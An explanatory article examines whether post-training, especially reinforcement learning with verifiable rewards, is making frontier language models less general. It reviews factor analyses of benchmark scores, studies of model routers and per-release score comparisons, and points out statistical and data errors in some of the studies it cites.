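# Are frontier AI models becoming less general? Post-training and the evidence for narrow specialisation

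## What it would mean for AI models to become less general

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The most capable are called frontier models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer as assistants for writing, programming, research and many other tasks. For several years, each generation improved on the last at almost everything, including tasks its developers had never thought about. Some researchers now suspect that this broad improvement has stopped. Developers have moved effort towards mathematics and code, and these researchers suspect that models are getting better in those areas while becoming less general.

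"Less general" can mean at least five things, and a model may be less general in one sense but not the others. Knowing how developers make these models helps to distinguish these meanings.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, the broadest stage. The developer runs the model over a large and varied collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nobody has to decide which skills the model should acquire. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a strong base model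 named George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. A model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

That further training is called post-training, and it includes everything after pretraining that shapes how the model behaves and what it is good at. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by other models. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers score only its predictions of the answer, not of the question. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, used roughly 10,000 such examples, while Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million.

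Training on human preferences comes next. People find it easier to recognise a good tone or a helpful explanation than to specify one, so developers ask them to compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score *r*, such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A scores one point higher. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. They normally subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts from its starting point. Lambert's reason for the penalty is that the model already has valuable abilities, so the optimisation should not move it too far from where it began.

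The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct. This training is on-policy, so the model learns from answers it has just produced, whereas in SFT it usually learns from someone else's.

RLVR at first used little computing power compared with pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the method in early 2025 with R1, for which Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain its base model. The share then grew quickly. Andrej Karpathy (2025) recounts in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that developers found RLVR such good value that they gave it computing power meant for pretraining, so the models of 2025 stayed about the same size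 but went through much longer reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were choosing a set of domains, training a separate specialist model for each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then teaching a single final model from all of them. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4.

### Why people expected general progress, and why some began to doubt it

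The expectation goes back to GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, yet it could do some reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this to the variety of the text, which naturally contained examples of many tasks. Since those tasks were part of predicting text in general, the company expected more data and computing power to improve performance on them further.

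Results from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, confirmed this. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described each task to the model in words, sometimes with a few examples, and did no further training. Average performance over 42 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rose steadily with model size, although some reading and inference tests stayed hard even for the largest model. The researchers also warned that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks may become "overly specific to the training distribution" and do poorly on other data.

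OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, revived that worry. It was the first prominent reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), also reported a comparison in which people judged answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the preview version of o1 by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural language tasks. o1 was hardly a narrow model, since it also beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But the results did show that a model can improve greatly at some tasks without improving at all of them.

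*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a fuller case for a reversal a year later. In pretraining, each token can teach the model at most 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on long tasks, before it receives a single bit. Reinforcement learning has still produced striking gains, and the essay suggests that this is because it sacrifices breadth. A model pretrained for the skills its developer cared about also learned fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics, so a better benchmark score tended to go with improvement in areas nobody had tested, a spillover that isn't built into reinforcement learning.

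The essay presents this as a hypothesis, and its arithmetic gives only an upper limit on how much a model could learn. A model may not learn everything in its pretraining data, and one bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web comment.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the opposite. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that pretraining once looked narrow too. GPT-1 was trained on a small collection of fiction and generalised badly, and broad ability came with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of web text. He thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks, and that models will generalise as the tasks multiply. The disagreement is about whether breadth depends on the training method or on the variety of the data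 and tasks used.

### Five readings of "less general"

The simplest meaning is absolute loss, where a newer model does worse on some task than the model it replaces. To confirm this, a tester would give both models the same questions under the same conditions, including the same limit on reasoning, and find a drop too large to be chance. Small drops are hard to establish. If two models each get about half of 100 questions right, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a 5-point drop. The tester would need about 800 questions for a 5-point drop to equal two standard errors.

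Uneven progress is a milder change, in which no ability falls but some rise much faster than others. The evidence would be a capability profile (a model's scores across many kinds of task, read as a pattern rather than averaged) that becomes more lopsided from one release to the next. Karpathy describes this when he writes that models "spike" near the domains where automatic checking is possible. How uneven the progress looks depends heavily on the measuring scale. On a saturated benchmark, where the leading models all score near the maximum, even a real advance barely shows. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) instead defines generality as comprehensive success up to a given level of difficulty, and measures it separately from capability. By this definition, a system that solves nearly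 all easy tasks and no hard ones is more general than one that solves the same number of tasks scattered across easy and hard.

Their measure applies to a single system, whereas weaker correlation between abilities is a property of a whole population of models. If the models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at law and translation, one statistical dimension, the general factor, will account for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. If the general factor is weakening, it will account for a smaller share of those differences among recent models than among older ones, on comparable benchmarks. Developers specialising in different directions would be enough to cause this, even if no individual model got worse at anything.

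Models would also be less general if transfer shrank, meaning that training on some tasks brought less improvement on others. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered an analogy in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. To confirm that transfer has shrunk, a researcher would have to show that the same gain on trained tasks now brings a smaller gain elsewhere. For example, a ten-point gain in coding might once have come with a six-point gain on untrained tasks, and now come with a two-point gain. The researcher would need to know what the training contained, which developers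 seldom publish. Benchmarks are a poor guide because, as Karpathy complains, developers build training tasks that closely resemble them.

Finally, a model might give a narrower range of answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses the term *output diversity collapse* for post-trained models producing more uniform text than the base models they came from. A researcher would test for this by giving a model the same request many times and counting the distinct answers. Diversity is separate from accuracy, and losing it matters only for some tasks. It is a loss if a model opens a hundred stories with the same scene, even a good one, but not if it always gives the same correct answer to a sum.

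### A worked example

Suppose an old model scores 50 on coding, 50 on science and 50 on prose, and its successor scores 80, 70 and 45. The average has risen from 50 to 65, but the prose score has fallen, so a developer and a novelist could fairly disagree about whether the new model is better.

The new model scores 5 points lower in prose, which is an absolute loss if the test was long enough to be reliable. Scores that were level across the three areas now span 35 points. Strictly, this is not uneven progress, because one score fell, but it would have been if the new model had scored 52 in prose. Whether the new model is better on average depends on how a user's work is divided. For someone who splits their non-prose work equally between coding and science, it is worse overall only if prose makes up more than five-sixths of their work.

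Measuring the correlation between abilities requires more than one model. If two rivals to the new model score 84, 74 and 49, and 76, 66 and 41, all three models are lopsided, but they rank in the same order on every test, and one general factor explains the differences between them perfectly. If the rivals instead score 45, 80 and 70, and 70, 45 and 80, all three models average 65, but the correlation between any two abilities is negative. So if every developer specialised in code, their models could be very uneven while the general factor remained intact.

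The 20-point gain in science might have transferred from the training in coding, or the developer might have trained on science as well. Only the training record could show which. A hundred varied stories and a hundred near-copies of one story could both get a prose score of 45, so the score doesn't measure variety.

### Timing and cause

Suppose further that the new model went through far more reinforcement learning than the old one. This would not be enough to show that the change in post-training caused the fall in the prose score. Between two releases, a developer may also change the pretraining text, the model's size, the fine-tuning examples and the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Any of these could lower the score by 5 points.

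Comparing a post-trained model with its own base model removes some of the doubt, because both share the same pretraining, but it does not separate the effects of the different post-training stages. The comparison is also hard to make fairly. A base model may fail a test because it keeps generating text after a correct answer, and post-training may then appear to have added knowledge when it has only taught the format.

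To isolate the cause, researchers have to give the training in question to one copy of a model and compare it with a control copy on the same tests, ideally over several runs to average out chance. The right control depends on the claim. If the claim is that reinforcement learning on mathematics damages writing, the control is a copy that gets no further training. To test whether developers are trading breadth for depth, researchers should instead train the control on broad material with the same amount of computing power, because a model can lose no ability and still end up less general than broader training could have made it.

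*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of evidence. One of its studies is observational and compares released models with their base models; the other trains models on a single domain and tests them on the rest. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning using only mathematics data, so that a difference in the outcome points to the method rather than the subject matter. That distinction matters because Sutskever, who suggested to Patel that reinforcement learning may make models "too single-minded and narrowly focused", also offered a second explanation, that developers choose their training tasks with the benchmarks in mind. If he is right about the tasks, the same method with a wider range of tasks would produce a broader model.

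## Whether one general ability still explains benchmark scores

If developers are turning models into specialists, a model's score on one kind of task should predict its scores on other kinds less well than it used to. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that this has happened. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains this. In most collections of human tests, one statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. Krakauer applied this method from intelligence research to AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He concludes that the general factor among models grew stronger until early 2024 and has weakened since.

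The evidence for the fall comes from very few models, though, and analyses with many more still find a dominant general factor in 2026.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

Principal component analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Because benchmarks use different scales, the analyst first converts each score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that benchmark's average. Every benchmark then has a variance of 1, so five benchmarks have a total variance of 5. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. A component's variance is its eigenvalue, λ, and dividing λ by the number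 of benchmarks gives the component's share of the total variance.

If all the weights in the first component are positive, a model scores high on it by doing well on all the benchmarks, and the component serves as a general factor. The share of variance it explains depends mostly on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks has correlation r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (K − 1)r. For four benchmarks, a correlation of 0.90 gives an eigenvalue of 3.7, or 92.5% of the variance. The share falls to 62.5% at a correlation of 0.50 and to 25% at zero, where each benchmark accounts for a quarter of the variance.

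The participation ratio converts all the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions. It is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, (Σλ)² / Σλ². For four benchmarks, eigenvalues of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 16/16, or one dimension. Eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give 16/8, or two, and four equal eigenvalues give four.

Even random numbers produce a first component larger than the others, especially when the table has few rows. Researchers allow for this with parallel analysis. In Krakauer's version, the analyst shuffles each column separately to destroy any real relationship between the benchmarks, recalculates the eigenvalues, and repeats this 10,000 times. A component counts as real only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of those from the shuffled tables.

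### The reported rise and fall

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most scores come from the developers' own reports, and more than half the table is empty, because the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out and developers have stopped reporting the older ones. Only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Among those 19, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance and weights the five benchmarks almost equally.

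To see how this changed over time, Krakauer dropped GPQA Diamond, which left 22 models with complete data, and analysed each period separately.

| Release dates | Models | Mean correlation between benchmarks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
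| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that until early 2024 every developer followed the same recipe, training larger networks on more text, so all abilities rose together. Their methods then diverged, with some developers fine-tuning models for code, some adopting designs in which only part of the network handles each token, and some training models to use tools or to reason at length before answering. The last period begins with OpenAI's o1, so by his account the general factor was weakest just when RLVR was taking over.

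When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time in order of release, the fall almost disappeared. On four benchmarks, the first component's share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and was still 93.3% at the end. He thinks the older models in the pool hide the recent decline. A test for a change of direction in this sequence was significant (p = 0.004), but he warns that each value shares nearly all its data with the one before.

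### Only four models after September 2024

The most dramatic figure, 64%, comes from four models. Krakauer says that parallel analysis cannot work with four models and four benchmarks, and he calls the result descriptive. Random, unrelated scores would give a similar figure, since the first component in a table of that size would account for around 60% of the variance on average. Even in the period with seven models, the first component reached 64% in one in twenty of Krakauer's shuffled tables.

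He also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for these four models and suggests that it may mark a second ability, connected with long reasoning. That value can't be right, because the eigenvalues for four benchmarks add up to 4 and the first component accounts for 64% of that total, or 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the rest combined. The second eigenvalues in this part of the paper appear to be too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. The error is small for large samples but is a third when n is 4. Correcting it gives 1.41, which is consistent with the ratio of 1.8 to 1 between the first two eigenvalues that Krakauer reports elsewhere.

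A second eigenvalue of 1.41 is unremarkable too, because four models can produce at most three eigenvalues above zero, and three eigenvalues that add up to 4 average 1.33. In the seven analyses where Krakauer had enough models for parallel analysis, the first component passed every time and the second never did.

### The earlier drop and the spread of ability

The better evidence for a fall comes from all five benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% between March 2023 and March 2024 and 77% between April and September 2024, with seven models in each period. This drop was over by the time reasoning models such as o1 and R1 arrived, so RLVR on the scale of 2025 and 2026 cannot explain it. Other kinds of post-training, such as fine-tuning on code, may have contributed.

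The correlations may not have fallen. Krakauer's parallel analysis shows that each period has a general factor, but not that the factor is weaker in one period than in the other. With seven models, a correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.96, so the true value could easily be 0.90.

Even if the fall was real, it could have come from range restriction rather than specialisation. Range restriction means that two skills correlate less strongly when the members of a group are more alike. For example, marks in algebra and geometry correlate closely across all the pupils in a school, but much less among the finalists of a national mathematics competition, because the finalists are all good at both and the remaining differences are mostly small quirks and luck.

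The standard formula shows how large the effect can be. If two tests correlate at r in a wide group, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the original spread on one of them, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

With r = 0.90 and u = 0.5, the result is 0.72. Halving the spread of the underlying ability, while leaving the random variation in each test unchanged, gives 0.69. In Krakauer's data for four benchmarks, the mean correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73. If every pair of four benchmarks correlated at 0.72, the first component would explain 79% of the variance, and Krakauer found 80%.

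This calculation shows only that a narrower spread of ability could have produced the drop. Showing that it did would require measuring the spread in both periods. A narrowing is plausible because the period up to March 2024 lasted 13 months and included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, which has the lowest general score of all 19 models. The later period lasted about six months, and the average score had risen from 59% to 80%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, gives the same warning about its own correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, while benchmarks that cover only recent models may produce different rankings.

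Krakauer argues that time cannot explain the drop, because models hardly improve within six months. That addresses improvement over time, but models released in the same month can also differ widely in size and ability. When he removed the effect of release date from all 19 models' scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, the same as in April to September 2024. He takes this as a measure of where the field now stands. But release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance on each benchmark, so removing it also removes much of the spread. The adjusted figure also pools models from every period, including the one in which the general factor was strongest, so it can't describe the current state of the field.

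Saturation works in the same direction. By 2024, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), four strong models were within 4 points of one another on MMLU. When true scores are this close, chance accounts for more of the observed differences. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in the long run, its scores on different 200-question tests will have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 2 points, half the variance on that test is noise, and the test cannot be expected to correlate with any other at more than about 0.71. Krakauer describes a saturated benchmark as useless for factor analysis, but three of the four benchmarks he uses to compare periods (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval) were among the first to saturate.

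### Dimensionality and trade-offs

Two further results in the paper seem to support specialisation. The first is a reported rise in the effective number of dimensions on five benchmarks, from 1.3 to 1.9, as reasoning models arrived, but Krakauer's final data do not show this rise. The eigenvalues he lists for the full set of 19 models (4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03) give a participation ratio, the measure of effective dimensions, of about 1.24, and he gives 1.23 in his discussion section. A ratio of 1.9 is possible only if the first component accounts for less than 73% of the variance, and he reports 90%.

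Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from every score and correlates what remains. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, with a mean of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of trade-offs between abilities, which the general factor normally masks.

Simple arithmetic would produce almost the same number. Because the five weights are nearly equal, subtracting the first component is close to subtracting each model's own average, and a model's five deviations from its average always add up to zero. If it is above its average on some benchmarks, it has to be below on others. Suppose the five deviations each have variance v and an average covariance of c. Their sum has variance 5v + 20c, and since the sum is always zero, c must equal −v/4. The correlations therefore average −0.25 whether or not there are trade-offs.

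Individual pairs could still be informative, and the remainders for coding and science are strongly negatively correlated. But this would mean only that models that do better on one than their overall level predicts tend to do worse than predicted on the other, and both scores may still have gone up.

### The general factor in larger collections

Krakauer's 90% is high by the standards of this research. For comparison, he cites David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, whose 2024 study of 591 models on 12 tests found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it general achievement because it looked more like acquired knowledge than skill at solving unfamiliar problems.

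Epoch AI's data cover more varied benchmarks. Across 15 of them, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted these benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test, which would be surprising if developers were producing narrow specialists.

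The general factor looks weaker in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains only about half of the variance, though all its weights are positive and fairly similar. Some of the difference from Krakauer's 90% must come from the choice of tests, which include video understanding, operating a computer and playing games as well as exams. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from the five most similar cases. The two percentages come from different tests and models, so the lower one is not evidence of a decline.

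Artificial Analysis provides more comparable figures because it runs every model on its leaderboard through the same tests under the same conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models from this leaderboard and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) took a snapshot of the leaderboard on 6 July 2026, well into the period when reinforcement learning was supposedly making models narrower. The snapshot included 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. These benchmarks range from science questions and instruction following to professional tasks and long terminal sessions.

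Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Only the first component passed parallel analysis, with an eigenvalue of 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The eigenvalues imply a participation ratio of about 1.6 out of a possible 12. Zhu had expected that the four benchmarks closest to paid work might form a separate factor, but they did not under the rule he had set in advance.

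The leaderboard mixes small, old models with the newest large ones, which also counts against this result, because a wide range of models raises correlations just as a narrow range lowers them. Zhu grouped a larger set of 409 configurations by their profiles and found two clusters, a weaker one with a median release date of September 2025 and a stronger one with a median of March 2026. These were tiers of overall ability rather than groups of specialists, but such a large gap between tiers is bound to strengthen the general factor. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor.

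When Zhu controlled for release date, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance dropped from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true change could have been zero. Parallel analysis still found only one factor.

The general factor reflects model size as well as date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyses an older public leaderboard and argues that the dominant factor there is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Larger models were better at everything, so any method of extracting a common dimension from the scores will pick up size. The general factor is therefore weaker evidence of generality than its name suggests.

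A fair test of Krakauer's claim would run the same unsaturated benchmarks on dozens of models from 2024 and dozens from 2026, with an equally wide range of models in each group. The two analyses of Artificial Analysis data come closest to a repeated measurement, and their results, 75% and then 79%, show no decline. But they are only months apart and use different benchmarks and slightly different statistics, so they cannot rule out a decline since early 2024.

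### How much a single number misses

Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors exist alongside the dominant first one. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but that up to three were above chance level. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, studied 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors. Part of the disagreement is about the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. As Zhu points out, Maimon and colleagues kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 and aimed for a target share of total variance, which lets in more factors than parallel analysis does. Using more benchmarks also makes it more likely that a few similar ones will group together as a separate factor.

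Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For the four work-related benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically solid and also appeared on most of the other eight benchmarks. It reversed when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data less well overall. A single number therefore loses some real information about what a model is good at, but not much.

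Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models. A router is software that chooses which model answers each query. If models specialise, a router that sends legal questions to one model and programming questions to another should do better than always using the same model. Wang and colleagues tested 26 models, including GPT-5.6 (released in July 2026) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026). They used 800 questions from eight categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and tool use.

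Wang and colleagues analysed answers to individual questions, which avoids some of the problems of averaged benchmark scores. In their simplest description, each model has one capability θ, each question has one difficulty d, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)). This fitted the results well. They then gave every model up to eight extra strengths, which could raise or lower its chances on particular kinds of question. The average prediction error (the negative log-likelihood) fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, which means that the probability typically assigned to the actual result rose from about 76% to 79%. They had deliberately favoured specialisation in this test by fitting the models' strengths to the same questions they used for evaluation.

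None of the six commercial routers examined did better, in any of 14 settings, than choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same cost. Poor design accounts for some of that, but beating random choice would have been easier if the models had been specialists. SPROUT, an older collection of 13 models, showed more specialisation, and picking a model by the source of the question worked better there than picking one by the question's difficulty. The two collections differ in many ways, so this is weak evidence about a trend, but it goes against the idea that models are becoming more specialised.

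Wang and colleagues add that specialisation can still matter when choosing among frontier models. Their 26 models range from cheap to expensive, so differences in overall capability far outweigh any others. The two or three best models are much closer in overall capability, so a modest difference in coding or mathematics may be the largest difference between them.

The number of dimensions also depends on who takes the tests. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern, so no single scale can rank both. A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index to people as well as models uses four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, so the scores alone could not determine the axes. Repeated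 runs produced the same axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. The four axes are useful for comparing models with people, but they don't show that models have become less alike.

### Differences between developers

Epoch AI's component analysis gives some idea of how models differ in specialisation. Its second component, which was borderline statistically significant, puts positive weight on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. The largest weights are 0.42 on The Agent Company (simulated office work), 0.37 on OSUniverse and 0.35 on OSWorld (both computer operation), and 0.33 on an environment based on the factory-building game Factorio. The negative weights are on video understanding (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest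 tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems (−0.26).

The component got the nickname "Claudiness" after a colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest values are all Claude models, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI sees this as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately (a "contingent" world) rather than that a single underlying ability drives them all (a "deep" one).

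The component reflects a difference between companies that existed before RLVR became a large part of training, rather than the arrival of reasoning models. The two most Claude-like models are the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was a reasoning model. The other end includes GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, as well as the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini.

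Epoch AI has since tracked the difference using versions of its Capabilities Index. The general index combines 41 benchmarks on one scale. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same one, and it can still be used after individual benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

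Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how the same method yields separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties fixed and recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

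Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses these figures to compare generations of Claude. The models have done better in software than their general index would predict in most generations, including recent ones. They have done worse in mathematics, but that gap may be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general index, closer than earlier models. If Anthropic's focus on coding were making its models steadily more uneven, the gap in mathematics should have grown.

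These figures cannot show whether coding has advanced faster than mathematics across the industry over the long term, because Epoch AI scales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

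## Gains and losses from one release to the next

Because a strong general factor can coexist with losses in individual models, researchers also have to compare each model with the one it replaced.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares public coding and science scores for 34 models that ten developers released between June 2024 and March 2026. The coding scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that engineers have confirmed are solvable, and the science scores come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The two scores have a correlation of 0.72, but Amin focuses on the exceptions, because a model that codes much better than others with similar science scores may come from a developer that has put coding first.

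### Measuring a model's emphasis

Amin fits a straight line through the 34 models:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

A model's residual is its science score minus the score the line predicts from its coding score. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8 in coding, so the line predicts 0.513 × 80.8 + 46.4, or about 87.9, in science. Its science score is 91.3, so its residual is about +3.4. A positive residual means the model is stronger in science than its coding score predicts. Amin treats models within 5 points of the line as balanced and flags those more than 10 points away.

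Google's models have an average residual of +5.5, OpenAI's +3.1, DeepSeek's +1.9 and Anthropic's −6.9. DeepSeek's residual fell over four releases, from +11.2 for V2.5 to −4.7 for V3.2, which Amin interprets as a lasting turn towards coding that began in pretraining. Anthropic's residual swung back and forth, dropping to −13.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and returning to +3.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Amin attributes these swings to post-training and concludes that post-training shifts reverse within a release, while pretraining shifts persist. If that were true, any narrowing from reinforcement learning would be fairly easy to undo.

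### Wrong scores behind the main findings

The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a mistake. For a coding score of 79.6, the line predicts a science score of 87.2, so a residual of −13.1 implies an actual score of 74.1. Anthropic's system card for the model gives 89.9%, averaged over ten runs, which changes the residual to +2.7. The supposed recovery from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 also gets the order wrong, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 first.

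DeepSeek's apparent drift towards coding rests on a similar mistake. Amin lists science scores of 66.2 for V2.5 and 75.9 for V3, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these as results on MMLU-Pro, an easier test than GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, the models scored 41.3 and 59.1. Amin's figures for V3.2 also differ slightly from those in DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

| Model | Coding and science scores in Amin | Residual | Developer's published scores | Residual on the same line |
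|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 16.8 and 66.2 | +11.2 | 22.6 and 41.3 | −16.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 42.0 and 75.9 | +8.0 | 42.0 and 59.1 | −8.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.4 and 79.9 | −4.7 | 73.1 and 82.4 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 and 74.1 | −13.1 | 79.6 and 89.9 | +2.7 |

With the published scores, DeepSeek's models moved towards science, if anything. How far they moved depends on the fitted line, which the wrong scores had flattened. Refitting it with these four corrections raises the correlation between coding and science from 0.72 to about 0.85. V2.5 then has a residual of about −7 and V3.2 about −2, so the drift towards coding still disappears.

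Anthropic's average on the original line also changes, rising from −6.9 to −4.7, which is balanced under Amin's own rule. Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's range of small, cheap models, is the only recent Claude model still far below the line, at −13.0. Amin treats models of different sizes as successive steps by one developer, so the release of a small model can look like a change of direction. Without Haiku, Anthropic's residuals rise from around −12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to around +3 for the three newest models, a move away from an emphasis on coding.

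The claim about training stages has little support left. Amin mostly infers the stage from the pattern, attributing lasting shifts to pretraining and temporary ones to post-training, so the trajectories could hardly have contradicted the theory. DeepSeek built R1 by giving V3's base model different post-training, so pretraining cannot explain why R1's residual is 11 points higher than V3's once V3's score is corrected. Post-training can also change coding scores substantially. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4 Flash from July 2026 solved 82.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line environment, compared with 61.8% for the preview version.

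### Emphasis, reasoning time and test conditions

Even an accurate residual would not reveal an absolute loss. If a model scores 60 in coding and 80 in science, and its successor scores 80 and 85, the residual falls from +2.8 to −2.4 although the new model is better at both. A single residual also hides the broad improvement from DeepSeek's V2.5 to V3. V3 scored higher on all 22 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both results, including Chinese knowledge, long documents and instruction following.

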